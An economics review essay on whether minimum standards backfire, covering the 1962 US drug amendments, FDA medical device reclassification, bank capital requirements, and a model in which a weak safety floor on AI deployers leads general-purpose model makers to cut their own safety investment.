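Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, asked whether buyers had gained from the 1962 drug amendments. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with a single formula never sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. The number of other new drugs introduced, mostly combinations of existing ones, fell from 298 a year to 94.

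Introductions might have fallen without the law, since they had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before it passed. Peltzman therefore estimated how many drugs companies would have introduced without the amendments, using the equation

n = k(N* − N).

In this equation, n is the number of new drugs in a year, N is the number of formulas already developed, and N* is the number that companies want to have available. He assumed that N* rises with the number of prescriptions and with spending on doctors about two years earlier, since companies judge the future market from the recent one. Using data for 1948 to 1962, he estimated k at about two thirds, meaning that companies closed two thirds of the gap between N and N* each year. The equation fit the rises and falls in new drugs over those years well, including the slump after 1959.

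He then put the actual figures for prescriptions and spending on doctors after 1962 into the equation. It predicted 41 new drugs a year, compared with the 16 that appeared, so he attributed the whole fall of about 25 a year to the law.

That conclusion depends on a recovery that did not happen. The equation rests on 15 yearly observations and does not account for how many promising discoveries chemists had left to make. If introductions without the law had instead stayed at the 1962 level of 27, the law would account for a loss of 11 a year.

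Comparing American drug introductions with British ones gives an estimate that doesn't depend on Peltzman's equation. American introductions were 1.13 times the British number in 1960–61 and 0.52 times in 1966–71. If British companies show what American ones would have done without the amendments, the law still cut introductions by 54%, compared with 66% on Peltzman's model. Together with his American counts, the ratios also imply that British introductions fell by roughly a fifth, so something besides the American law was probably at work. Peltzman argued that the American law had discouraged some British projects too, because British companies sold heavily in the United States.

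### Were the missing drugs worth having?

Losing 25 drugs a year would be a gain if the drugs were useless. Peltzman tried to find out whether they were by looking at what buyers did. If exaggerated claims had misled buyers, sales of pre-1962 drugs should have fallen as doctors learned the truth. But drugs introduced in 1960–62 had the same average market share four years after launch as one year after, at a slightly lower price. He concluded that early buyers had judged the drugs about right.

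He estimated that the drugs that never appeared would have been worth $300 million to $400 million a year to patients, and that weaker competition added about $50 million in costs. The money saved on ineffective drugs was at most $100 million to $150 million, and probably less than half of that. The net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10% on the $5 billion that Americans spent on drugs. These figures are rough orders of magnitude, because his two estimates of how strongly demand responded to price differed by a factor of ten and he used a point halfway between them.

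Steady sales do not show that a drug works. Many patients recover without help, and a doctor who sees them recover may keep prescribing a drug that does nothing. Leland thought a minimum standard could help when buyers cannot judge quality, and that problem is more plausible for medicines than for most products.

Peltzman responded to the objection by checking his result against expert opinion. He counted the drugs that the American Medical Association's drug guide described as possibly ineffective or as no better than a cheaper drug. Of 80 drugs from 1960–62, 8 were possibly ineffective and 8 were no better than a cheaper drug. Of 94 drugs from 1964–70, the counts were 2 and 7. Doubtful drugs therefore fell from 20% to just under 10% of the total, though the samples are small enough that chance could explain the change. The 16 doubtful drugs from before the law lost about 13% of their market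 share each year, which suggests that doctors did learn, though slowly.

His estimate also omits combination drugs, which the same guide criticised heavily and whose numbers fell by two thirds. It omits older drugs too, which the law let the FDA withdraw after a review by the National Academy of Sciences. Removing useless drugs from those two groups would add to the benefits, but nobody can tell from his figures by how much.

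He also found that the average share new drugs took of their market fell from 10.7% to 6.4% after the law, and that their price relative to older drugs did not rise. This is hard for the law's defenders to explain, because buyers who valued the FDA's assurance should have bought more of each new drug or paid more for it.

Peltzman found that the amendments reduced innovation and welfare, but even on his account they did not backfire, because the drugs on sale did not get worse and doubtful ones probably became less common.

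### Who can afford to go first

The amendments also made each drug more expensive to develop. Peltzman estimated that they doubled research spending per new drug and delayed each drug's earnings by at least two years. Critics often cite much larger increases. A journal article published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, puts the cost of a new drug in 1976 at 10 to 20 times that of the early 1960s. But by Peltzman's measure, the cost was already growing by almost 15% a year after inflation before 1960. At that rate it would have risen about eightfold in fifteen years, so much of the increase may have had nothing to do with the amendments.

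Large companies can spread these costs over many products. In *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, Grabowski and Vernon named regulation as a major reason drug research had become more expensive and riskier, and found that innovation had become more concentrated in large multinationals.

Ariel Stern of Harvard Business School studied 30 years of FDA data and found that a novel medical device spends about 34% longer in the approval process than the first device to follow it, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*. The delay takes up 16 to 21% of the time that a pioneer can expect to have the market to itself, and smaller firms are less likely to go first. Part of the problem is that nobody yet knows what evidence will satisfy the regulator, and Stern suggests that publishing guidelines promptly would help.

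### Devices in a lighter class

Rogers studied what happened when the FDA relaxed its rules. The agency moved 12 device types, such as soft contact lenses for daily wear, from Class III to Class II. In 1996 and 1998 it moved a larger number, including hospital beds and ventilator tubing, from Class II to Class I.

He compared each reclassified device type with types whose class did not change but whose earlier record was similar. He repeated the comparison with devices for similar ailments, and with types that the FDA reclassified only years later. Before the changes, the reclassified devices and the comparison devices followed similar trends. Firms could hardly have prepared for the changes. The FDA took about ten years to decide on contact lenses, for example, largely because the key evidence was in companies' confidential applications.

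The table gives his preferred estimates per device type per year. Asterisks mark changes that differ from zero at the 5% level.

| | Class III to II: before | Change | Class II to I: before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents filed | 8.3 | +11.6* | 16.5 | +10.4 |
| Firms patenting there for the first time | 3.9 | +6.4* | 7.5 | +5.4* |
| Devices submitted to the FDA | 1.0 | +3.0* | – | – |
| Reported hospitalisations | 0.25 | +2.97* | 0.14 | −1.77* |
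| Reported life-threatening events | 0.07 | +0.67 | 0.07 | −0.65 |
| Reported deaths | 0.08 | +0.89 | 0.21 | −0.43 |

The move from Class III to Class II had the larger effect on innovation, as expected given the larger saving. Later patents also cited the new patents more often. Submissions to the FDA rose immediately, while patents rose gradually, so some of the early submissions were probably for existing products, including ones that Europe had already approved. Firms with the least FDA experience raised their submissions by about 850%, and those with the most by about 50%.

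The gain in patents from the move to Class I is less certain. It is clear relative to two of the comparison groups but not the preferred one, and it disappears when Rogers counts only patents in the main medical category.

Prices fell only after the move to Class I. Rogers reports a 32% drop in what insurers paid for outpatient procedures that use the devices, but that figure is a change in logarithms, equivalent to a drop of about 27%. When professional medical coders, instead of a language model, matched devices to procedures, the drop was about 13%. Rogers had only two years of prices from before the move, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

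Rogers states in his abstract that severe adverse events did not increase, which is a generous reading of the Class III results. Reported hospitalisations per device type rose from one every four years to about three a year. The rise is not significant against the other two comparison groups, and it may only reflect wider use, since far more of these devices reached the market. Rogers could not calculate injuries per procedure because only 3 of the 12 device types matched procedures in the insurance records, so it is unclear whether the devices themselves became more dangerous.

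### When compliance is a defence

The fall in injuries after the move to Class I is more surprising, and Rogers attributes it mainly to the courts. American patients can sue a manufacturer under state law, but in the 1990s courts often rejected claims about Class II devices because the FDA had cleared them, a doctrine called federal pre-emption. A Class I device has no FDA clearance for its maker to rely on, so the move to Class I removed both the cost of clearance and the legal protection.

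Suppose a stronger valve would cost a manufacturer $2 million and prevent injuries for which courts would award $5 million. If FDA clearance blocks those claims, the manufacturer saves nothing by fitting the valve, so it does only what the FDA requires. Without that protection, it would spend the $2 million to avoid paying $5 million. If the FDA's requirement is low, removing both the requirement and the protection therefore makes the product safer. But a firm with only $1 million in assets would leave the valve out even without the protection and risk bankruptcy, because it can't lose more than it has.

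Rogers found this difference in his data. After the move to Class I, the chance that a firm patented a safety feature rose by more than 150% among the largest third of listed firms and by less among smaller ones. Reports of serious harm also fell less among the smaller firms.

Marginal Revolution's *FDA Deregulation Increases Safety and Innovation and Reduces Prices* (2022) prefers another explanation, that innovation makes devices safer. A maker who must prove that a device is equivalent to an old one has a reason to avoid the latest technology, even when that technology is safer and cheaper.

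In 2015 the FDA moved more than 200 further device types from Class II to Class I, which helps separate the two explanations. By then most of them had already lost their protection in court, so their makers' liability barely changed. The number of firms patenting in these device types for the first time nearly doubled within two years, but reported injuries and recalls did not change measurably. The earlier safety gains therefore more likely came from liability than from freedom from old designs. The result also suggests that clearance had not been adding much safety to these devices.

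The evidence for the earlier gains also has problems. The estimated fall of 1.77 hospitalisations a year is larger than the starting level of 0.14, so it means that reports rose much less for the reclassified devices than for the comparison devices. The FDA's database was growing quickly at the time, and manufacturers' reports entered it in 1996, the year of the first wave. The FDA had also chosen device types that rarely hurt anyone, and these might have gained fewer reports even without reclassification.

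Rogers has partial answers. Reports from people other than manufacturers also fell relative to the comparison group, and harm per procedure fell for the 15 device types where he could measure it. Starting about seven years after the change, recalls ran at about half the comparison group's level.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court weakened the protection for Class II devices in general. Makers of the devices moved to Class I in 1998 had therefore already lost some of that protection, so the move can't have exposed them as much as the theory assumes.

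This is better evidence of a minimum standard lowering safety than anything in the nursing home or appliance studies, though I would not call it proof that the Class II requirement backfired. If the explanation is right, the harm came from treating compliance as a defence, which a legislature could end while keeping the standard. For Class III devices the defence has grown stronger, because *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) held that full approval blocks many claims under state law.

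### Where testing pays for itself

The case for approval requirements is strongest for risky products that doctors can't judge from their own patients. Matthew Grennan and Robert Town studied coronary stents, small tubes that hold heart arteries open, in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (2020). Europe required less testing of stents than the United States did. More testing delays new stents and keeps some off the market, but it helps doctors learn which ones work. In their estimated model, the American requirement was indistinguishable from the one that maximised total surplus, and Europe would have gained from more testing.

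The stent result and the device reclassifications are compatible if testing becomes less valuable as experience accumulates. Rogers related the change in safety after each reclassification to how long the type of device had existed. His fitted lines imply that moving a device type from Class III to Class II stops worsening safety once the type is about 30 years old, and more than 80% of Class III device types are already older than that. For moves from Class II to Class I, the age is about 63. The link with age is weaker on another measure of harm, where the result for moves to Class I could be due to chance. A regulator could therefore use age to decide which device types to review first, but should not reclassify on age alone.

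Rogers proposes compulsory liability insurance for small firms that can escape damages through bankruptcy. An insurer that has to pay for injuries would have a reason to check the product and to charge more to insure a dangerous one.

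## Minimum capital requirements for banks

Bank owners, like the small device makers that can escape damages through bankruptcy, can't lose more than they have put in. Suppose a bank has made $100 of loans with $92 from depositors and $8 from its shareholders. The $8 is the bank's capital. If borrowers fail to repay $5, the shareholders bear the whole loss. If borrowers fail to repay $10, the shareholders lose their $8, and the other $2 of losses falls on depositors or on the government fund that insures them. A minimum capital requirement sets the smallest share of a bank's assets that shareholders must fund. The bank lends this money out along with its deposits.

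Insured depositors have little reason to check how their bank uses their money, and this can make bad bets attractive to the bank's owners. Suppose a bank with $100 of assets can take a bet with even chances of gaining $8 or losing $12, an average loss of $2. If the bank has only $2 of capital, its owners either gain $8 or lose $2, so they gain $3 on average and take the bet. With $10 of capital, they would lose $1 on average and refuse it. Furlong and Keeley (1989), in *Capital Regulation and Bank Risk-Taking*, argued that more capital weakens the incentive to take risks for any bank that maximises its value.

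A capital requirement backfires if it makes banks more likely to fail. Economists have found two main ways this could happen. A bank might respond by choosing riskier assets, or the cost of the capital might lower its future profits, giving it less reason to avoid failure.

### More capital and riskier loans

Koehn and Santomero (1980), in *Regulation of Bank Capital and Portfolio Risk*, found that a higher capital requirement can make a bank's assets riskier and raise its chance of failure. For example, suppose a bank has $100 to invest. Deposits cost it 3%, safe bonds earn 3.5%, and business loans earn 6% on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The table shows the effect of raising the minimum from $5 of capital to $10, assuming that loan returns are normally distributed.

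| Capital | Business loans | Average return on capital | Chance of failure in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $20 | 23% | 0.11% |
| $10 | $20 | 13% | almost zero |
| $10 | $40 | 18% | 0.16% |
| $10 | $60 | 23% | 2.0% |

If the bank keeps its business loans at $20, doubling its capital makes failure almost impossible but cuts its owners' return from 23% to 13%. Owners who weigh the average return against its variance at a constant rate would double the loans to $40, which makes failure slightly more likely than before the capital requirement rose. Owners who insist on keeping their 23% return would have to triple the loans, and failure becomes almost 20 times as likely.

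Kim and Santomero (1988), in *Risk in Banking and Capital Regulation*, reached the same conclusion about a uniform minimum capital requirement. More cautious banks already meet it and don't change, while less cautious banks move into riskier assets. The requirement limits how much a bank borrows but not what it lends for. Nursing homes made a similar substitution when they used cheaper staff to meet a minimum for total staffing hours.

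Kim and Santomero's remedy was to require more capital against riskier assets. The minimum capital per dollar of an asset would be

(u − d)/(E − d),

where u is the asset's expected return, d is the cost of deposits, and E is the highest expected return on capital that the regulator will allow. The regulator works out E from the risks of the available assets and the chance of failure it will tolerate. If E is 23% in the example, a dollar of bonds needs 2.5 cents of capital and a dollar of business loans needs 15 cents. A bank with $20 of business loans then needs $5 of capital, one with $60 needs $10, and one with nothing but business loans needs $15. All three earn 23%, so a bank gains nothing on average by choosing a riskier mix.

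The first international capital standard, the Basel Accord of 1988, used risk weights of this general kind. The Basel Committee, the group of bank supervisors that wrote it, wanted required capital to reflect differences in risk and to stop discouraging banks from holding safe, liquid assets. But the Accord's risk categories were broad. A loan to a financially strong company required as much capital as a loan to a weak one, so a bank could still take more risk without holding more capital. *Capital requirements and bank behaviour* (1999), the Committee's review of the evidence, examined whether banks had done this.

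Furlong and Keeley disagree with Koehn and Santomero largely because they describe banks' owners differently. In Kim and Santomero's version, the owners dislike variation in their returns, and the model treats them as bearing losses beyond their capital. These owners gain nothing from shifting losses to the deposit insurer, so the model has no such incentive for more capital to reduce. In Furlong and Keeley's account, shifting losses is the main reason to gamble. Shareholders with many other investments probably fit their account better, while a family that has most of its wealth in one bank may be closer to Koehn and Santomero's.

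### Future profits as a reason for caution

A bank that fails loses its future profits, the value of which economists call its franchise value. A more profitable bank therefore has more reason to be careful. A capital requirement can make a bank get more of its funding from shareholders, who usually want a higher return than depositors. This can reduce the bank's future profits and weaken its reason for caution.

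Jürg Blum, in *Do capital adequacy requirements reduce risks in banking?* (1999), showed that a capital requirement can increase risk in a model with more than one period. If a bank expects the requirement to restrict its business next year, each extra dollar of capital it has then is worth more. When raising that capital from shareholders is too expensive, the bank may take more risk this year to try to earn it.

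Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000), in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, set out the choice in a model with two kinds of asset. A dollar in the prudent asset returns α. A dollar in the gambling asset returns γ, which is more than α, with probability θ, and much less than α otherwise. The gamble is worse on average, and if it fails the regulator closes the bank. The bank pays depositors r for each dollar and holds k of capital per dollar of deposits. Capital costs ρ per dollar, more than the prudent asset returns. The bank's average yearly profit per dollar of deposits is

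- if prudent: α(1 + k) − ρk − r
- if gambling: θ[γ(1 + k) − r] − ρk

Let δ be the weight the bank gives to a dollar of next year's profit compared with this year's. A prudent bank is then worth its yearly profit divided by (1 − δ). The bank stays prudent if

gambling profit − prudent profit ≤ (1 − θ) × δ × (value of a prudent bank).

The left side is the extra profit from gambling this year, and the right side is the chance that the gamble fails times the future profits the bank would lose.

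Requiring banks to hold more capital reduces the extra profit from gambling, because the owners lose their capital if the gamble fails. It also reduces future profits, because capital costs more than it earns, so the owners have less future profit to lose if the bank fails.

To see which effect is larger, suppose the prudent asset earns 6%. The gambling asset earns 10% nine times out of ten and otherwise loses half the money invested, so it earns 4% on average. Shareholders require a 12% return. A law caps deposit rates, and competition leads banks to pay the cap. The cap is 4.1% in a country where banks are patient (δ = 0.95) and 2.5% in another where they are less patient (δ = 0.90). The figures are in dollars per $100 of deposits, and the capital floor is a percentage of deposits.

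| Bank | Floor | Extra profit from gambling | Expected loss of future profits | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | none | 3.41 | 3.61 | prudent |
| Patient | 4% | 3.13 | 3.15 | prudent |
| Patient | 10% | 2.71 | 2.47 | gamble |
| Less patient | none | 3.25 | 3.15 | gamble |
| Less patient | 4% | 2.97 | 2.93 | gamble |
| Less patient | 10% | 2.55 | 2.61 | prudent |

A 10% floor makes the patient bank start gambling because the required capital costs it 60 cents a year. That cuts its profit when prudent from $1.90 to $1.30, which makes staying in business less valuable. A 4% floor costs less, and the bank stays prudent. The less patient bank cares less about future profits, so the 10% floor affects it mainly by putting its owners' money at risk, and it stops gambling.

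The highest deposit rate at which a bank stays prudent is

(1 − δ)(1 + k)(α − θγ)/(1 − θ) + δ[α(1 + k) − ρk],

where the returns include the dollar invested, so that 6% is 1.06. For the patient bank, this rate falls from 4.20% with no floor to 3.98% with a 10% floor. The floor therefore does harm only if the bank pays a rate between these two. Hellmann and colleagues show that a higher floor lowers this limit whenever δ is greater than

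(α − θγ)/[(α − θγ) + (1 − θ)(ρ − α)],

which is 0.92 here.

Shareholders who require a 12% annual return would normally value a dollar of next year's profit at about 89 cents, which puts δ below that threshold, so the floor would make banks safer. The same holds for other numbers, as long as δ matches the return that shareholders require. A floor then lowers the limit only when the limit is already below zero, so it could do harm only if the bank paid negative interest on deposits.

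### What happens when banks set their own deposit rates

Without a cap on deposit rates, banks raise rates to compete for deposits, and a gambling bank has more reason to do so. With no capital floor, the patient bank earns $5.31 a year on each $100 of deposits if it gambles and $1.90 if it is prudent, so it would pay more for extra deposits if it gambled. Hellmann and colleagues find that a high enough floor still makes banks prudent, but it has to be wastefully high. They argue that a lower floor combined with a cap on deposit rates would leave some people better off and nobody worse off.

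The cap on deposit rates can be higher than the rate prudent banks choose, because only a gambling bank would want to go above it. Hellmann and colleagues suggest setting it at a fixed margin above the yield on government debt. The old American cap, Regulation Q, was a fixed rate that fell below inflation after the 1973 oil shock. Savers moved their money elsewhere, and banks competed for deposits by giving away toasters and opening new branches.

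Their result is also less favourable to floors if shareholders can demand a higher return when every bank has to raise capital at once. If the 10% floor raised that return from 12% to 13%, the less patient bank in the table would go back to gambling. Hellmann and colleagues conclude that if these effects are strong enough, raising the floor can never make banks more prudent.

Repullo's *Capital Requirements, Market Power and Risk-Taking in Banking* (2002) models competition for deposits in more detail and finds the opposite. In the model, banks pass the whole cost of capital on to depositors. Suppose prudent loans earn 6%, capital costs 12%, and banks have enough market power to keep a margin of 1%. Without a floor, deposits pay 5%. With a floor of 10% of deposits, they pay 4.4%, and the bank's profit after paying for its capital is unchanged. Because future profits don't change either, the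 floor only puts more of the owners' money at risk, and it always makes prudent banking possible.

Savers in Repullo's model have nowhere else to put their money, so banks can pass the cost of capital requirements on to them through lower deposit rates. If savers can move to a money-market fund when deposit rates fall, banks have to bear part of the cost, and the effect that Hellmann and colleagues describe returns. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how easily savers can leave. Repullo also finds that a regulator who can recognise the gambling asset should require extra capital only against that asset. Banks would then stay prudent without holding more capital, and depositors would lose nothing.

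### Do banks with more capital fail less?

Allen Berger and Christa Bouwman found in *How does capital affect bank performance during financial crises?* (2013) that American banks with more capital were more likely to survive. This held for small banks at all times, and for medium and large banks mainly during banking crises. A legal minimum may not have the same effect, since cautious managers may choose both more capital and safer loans.

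After the 1988 Accord, G-10 banks that had fallen short of the new standard generally raised their capital without taking more credit risk. This counts against Koehn and Santomero's prediction, at least as a description of what most banks do. But a study that measures risk with the regulator's weights would miss a shift to riskier loans within the same risk category.

The working paper *Has regulatory capital made banks safer?* reports a less favourable result for large European banks whose requirements rose because regulators considered them important to the financial system. These banks raised their capital but also moved into riskier assets, and the added risk cancelled out the gain in solvency. This is the closest evidence to the substitution Kim and Santomero described, although it concerns an increase in an existing minimum and unusually large banks.

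There is also evidence that future profits make banks careful. Hellmann and colleagues cite Michael Keeley's 1990 finding that reforms that increased competition reduced the franchise value of American banks and increased bank failures in the 1980s. The finding supports one step in their argument, but profits fell because of competition, so it doesn't show that capital requirements reduce profits enough to make banks less careful.

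Capital may do more to limit the damage from a crisis than to prevent one. In *Bank Capital Redux*, Òscar Jordà and colleagues studied 17 countries from 1870 to 2013 and found that higher capital ratios did not predict fewer crises, but that economies whose banks had more capital recovered from crises faster.

### Lending that moves outside the banks

A capital requirement for banks doesn't apply to lenders that take no deposits, often called shadow banks. Suppose deposits cost a bank 4% and shareholders require 12%. Raising the capital requirement by 4 percentage points adds 32 cents a year to the cost of each $100 lent, or $800 a year on a $250,000 mortgage. A shadow bank without this cost can offer a lower rate and take the customer. Kim and Santomero warned in 1988 that banks could lose business in this way if rules became stricter.

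Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018), in *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks*, studied the American mortgage market, where shadow banks nearly doubled their share of new home loans between 2007 and 2015. They compared places where the regulatory burden on banks grew by different amounts because of capital requirements, the treatment of rights to collect mortgage payments, mortgage lawsuits, and a change of supervisor. Banks lent less where the burden grew more, and shadow banks filled only part of the gap, so some borrowers probably went without loans.

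"Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks" uses an estimated model to attribute about 60% of the growth in shadow banks to regulation and about 30% to technology. Online lenders grew especially fast, but they charged interest rates 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points higher than other shadow banks, so borrowers seem to have chosen them for convenience. Capital requirements account for only part of the 60%, which covers all four kinds of regulation in the model.

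A higher capital requirement can reduce the capital behind the average loan, even if every bank complies, because some lending moves to shadow banks. Suppose banks hold 8% capital and make 70% of mortgages, while shadow banks hold 4% and make the rest. The average mortgage then has 6.8% capital behind it. If the minimum for banks rises to 12% and their market share falls to 50%, the average rises to 8%. If their share falls below 35%, the average drops below 6.8%, and the rule has backfired for the market as a whole even though each remaining bank is better capitalised.

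The danger to the public also depends on who bears the losses. A shadow bank has no insured depositors, so its failure doesn't directly drain the deposit insurance fund. But taxpayers can still bear losses if it sold its mortgages to government-backed companies or borrowed from banks. Seru (2019), one of Buchak's co-authors, argued in a lecture that regulators should analyse a policy's effects on banks and shadow banks together.

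## The AI supply-chain model in which a weak safety rule lowers safety

A capital requirement for banks can move lending to firms that the requirement doesn't cover. Laufer and colleagues model a different case, in which the firm outside the rule works on the same product as the firm inside it and may respond to the rule by doing less of the work. The finished product can then be less safe than it would be without the rule, even though the rule requires no more safety than the product already had. They released a first version of the paper in 2025 and published a revised one in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026.

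### How the two firms decide

The generalist makes a general-purpose AI model, and the specialist adapts it for one use. Laufer's article for general readers, *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East), gives the example of a company that uses a model such as GPT or Claude to build software that summarises doctors' notes. Both firms can invest in performance, meaning how well the product does its job, and in safety, meaning anything that makes harm less likely or less severe, such as filters or training that stops a model from giving dangerous answers.

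The firms act in a fixed order.

1. A regulator announces a safety floor for the generalist, the specialist or both.
2. The generalist either stays out or builds a model with some level of safety and performance.
3. The specialist sees that model and either stays out or improves it further.
4. Buyers pay for the finished product, and the firms split the revenue. If either firm has stayed out, both earn nothing.

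To begin with, suppose that safety is the only thing the firms invest in. Let g be the level of safety that the generalist builds and s the level in the finished product. The payoffs are

- generalist: δrs − c₀g²
- specialist: (1 − δ)rs − c₁(s − g)²

Here r is what buyers pay for a unit of safety, c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each firm, and δ is the share of revenue that goes to the generalist. Each firm pays only for the safety it adds, and each further unit costs more than the last.

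The specialist moves last, so the analysis starts with its choice. With no rule, it adds safety until another unit would cost as much as it earns. It therefore adds (1 − δ)r/(2c₁), whatever the generalist has done. If the specialist faces a floor f, final safety is the larger of f and g + (1 − δ)r/(2c₁). If complying would mean a loss, the specialist stays out.

The generalist foresees all this. With no rule, its best choice is g = δr/(2c₀). With a floor on the specialist, it can instead build only enough safety to keep the specialist in business, which is f − √[(1 − δ)rf/c₁], or zero if that is negative. It picks whichever option earns it more. If the generalist also faces a floor, it can't go below that.

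### A worked example

Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1 and the revenue share is one half. With no rule, the generalist builds 0.25 and the specialist adds 0.25, so final safety is 0.50. Each firm receives 0.25, half of the revenue, and spends 0.0625, leaving a profit of 0.1875.

Suppose the law requires the specialist's product to have a safety of at least 0.49. This floor is weak because the product's safety is already 0.50. If the generalist keeps building 0.25, it still earns 0.1875. If it builds nothing, the specialist has to supply all 0.49. The specialist then receives 0.245 and spends 0.49² = 0.2401, so it stays in the market with a profit of 0.0049. The generalist spends nothing and earns 0.245, which is more than 0.1875. It therefore builds nothing, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

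The table shows how the outcome changes as the floor on the specialist rises.

| Floor on specialist | Safety built by generalist | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.1900 | 0.0456 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.2450 | 0.0049 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.2973 | 0 |
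| 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.4142 | 0 |

A safety floor of 0.30 has no effect. At 0.38 the generalist stops investing, and the product's safety suddenly drops by almost a quarter. Safety then rises with the floor and exceeds the unregulated level once the floor is above 0.50.

The floor of 0.49 cuts the specialist's profit by 97% and raises the generalist's by 31%. The specialist's loss looks this severe partly because the example leaves out performance. If buyers value performance as much as safety, and the two cost the same to provide, each firm earns another 0.1875 and the specialist remains comfortably profitable under the floor. The generalist's decision about safety doesn't change.

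### Why the generalist stops investing

With no rule, each unit of safety the generalist builds raises the final level by one unit, because the specialist always adds the same 0.25. The generalist invests because it receives half of what buyers pay for that unit.

Under the floor of 0.49, the specialist has to deliver 0.49 whether the generalist builds 0, 0.10 or 0.20. Buyers pay the same amount in each case, so the generalist's effort earns it nothing. Its effort raises the final level only if it builds more than 0.24, because the specialist then chooses to exceed the floor. To get that benefit, the generalist also has to pay for the first 0.24, and the benefit doesn't justify the total cost.

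Laufer and colleagues compare the generalist's model to a base camp from which the specialist climbs. The generalist can set up the camp lower if it knows the law will make the specialist climb to a given height anyway. In his article for general readers, Laufer uses the example of restaurants. If the law required restaurants to inspect every ingredient but required nothing of their suppliers, the suppliers might relax their own checks.

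### Which floors do harm

The range of harmful floors in this example is easy to work out. With no rule, final safety is 0.5 whatever the revenue share, because the generalist builds δ/2 and the specialist adds (1 − δ)/2. The generalist earns δ/2 − δ²/4. If it builds nothing and the specialist just meets a floor of f, the generalist earns δf. It prefers to build nothing when

f > 1/2 − δ/4.

A floor lowers safety if it is above this value and below 0.5. With equal revenue shares, the harmful range is 0.375 to 0.5. If the generalist receives a tenth of the revenue, the range narrows to 0.475 to 0.5, because a firm with a small share builds little safety without the floor and so saves little by stopping.

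The specialist must also be willing to do all the work. Its profit when the generalist builds nothing is (1 − δ)f − f², which is negative if f is above 1 − δ. At the bottom of the harmful range, this happens only if the generalist's share, δ, is more than two thirds. With a larger share, the generalist has to build some safety to keep the specialist from leaving, and the formula no longer gives the bottom of the range. At a share of 0.9, for example, the range starts at 0.29 instead of 0.275. This is close to the worst case, in which a floor can cut safety by about 42%. At a share of 0.99, the range starts at 0.33, because the specialist keeps so little that the generalist has to do most of the work.

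A floor at or above 0.5 can't backfire, because any product that meets it is at least as safe as the unregulated one. The floor can still be so high that nobody makes the product. In this example, that happens once the floor on the specialist passes 2, four times the unregulated level.

### How general the result is

The same reasoning works for many other costs and revenues. Suppose the floor is a small amount e below the unregulated level, and the generalist cuts its own safety by 2e. The specialist would like to let the final level fall by 2e too, but the floor limits the fall to e. The generalist loses revenue on e units of safety but saves the cost of 2e units. At its unregulated choice, the last unit of safety cost the generalist exactly what it earned, so saving the cost of twice as many units as it loses revenue on must leave it better off.

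With e = 0.01 in the example, the generalist cuts its safety from 0.25 to 0.23. This lowers its cost by 0.0096 and its revenue by 0.0050, so its profit rises. Cutting safety to zero raises its profit even more.

Laufer and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for products with both safety and performance. Suppose that adding p units of performance and q units of safety costs a firm

Ap² + 2Xpq + Bq².

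If X is negative, performance and safety are cheaper to improve together, and if X is positive, improving one makes the other more expensive to improve, as when a filter that blocks dangerous answers also blocks useful ones. Buyers pay m for each unit of performance and r for each unit of safety. Some weak safety floor on the specialist backfires whenever, for both firms, X is smaller than each of √(AB), Ar/m and Bm/r. If A, B, m and r all equal 1, the condition is X < 1.

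The condition ensures that the firms invest in both performance and safety when there is no rule. If they invested only in performance, unregulated safety would be zero and no floor could lower it. (The 2025 version of the theorem places the harmful floor just below the safety that the generalist builds, apparently a slip for the safety of the finished product. In the example, a floor just below 0.25 has no effect.)

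The theorem guarantees that some harmful floor exists, but it doesn't give the size of the harm or the width of the range of harmful floors. Laufer and colleagues say the range can be narrow. Their proof covers only costs that rise with the square of investment, but they expect the result to hold more widely, and the argument above supports that expectation.

They also solved 49,686 games by computer, one for each combination of 507 pairs of floors and 98 revenue shares. These games show how the outcome varies with the floors and the revenue share, but they all use the same costs and the same revenue per unit of safety and performance. The evidence that backfiring doesn't depend on one choice of costs therefore comes from the theorem.

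### If the firms can renegotiate

A specialist facing a new rule might ask for a larger share of the revenue. Laufer and colleagues used the 49,686 games to check whether this would prevent backfiring. They let the firms choose the revenue share after learning the rule but before investing. The firms chose the share that maximised their combined profit, the product of their profits (the Nash bargaining solution), or the smaller of their two profits. Under each of these three methods, at least one pair of floors backfired.

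The one-attribute example shows why renegotiation doesn't fully solve the problem. With a floor of 0.49, firms that maximise their combined profit give the generalist 87.75% of the revenue. The generalist then builds 0.245, because the specialist would leave if the generalist built less. Their combined profit is 0.370, close to the 0.375 they earned without a rule, but the specialist gets none of it. Under the other two methods, the generalist receives 25.5% of the revenue and builds nothing, and each firm earns 0.125. Safety is 0.49 in every case.

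But renegotiation prevents harm from lower floors. With a floor of 0.40 and equal shares, safety would fall to 0.40. If the firms cut the generalist's share to just under 40%, the generalist no longer gains by stopping. It builds 0.20, the specialist adds 0.30, and safety stays at 0.50. All three methods lead to this outcome. With fixed equal shares, the harmful range started at 0.375. With renegotiation, it starts between 0.43 and 0.47, depending on the method, and its width falls from 0.125 to between 0.03 and 0.07.

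Real firms would fall somewhere between these cases. A large software company can probably bargain with a model maker over terms, but a small one that buys access at a listed price can't.

### Floors on both firms

Laufer and colleagues also find that floors can raise both safety and the two firms' profits. In the example, floors of 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the specialist raise safety from 0.50 to 1. Each firm receives 0.50 and spends 0.25, so its profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25.

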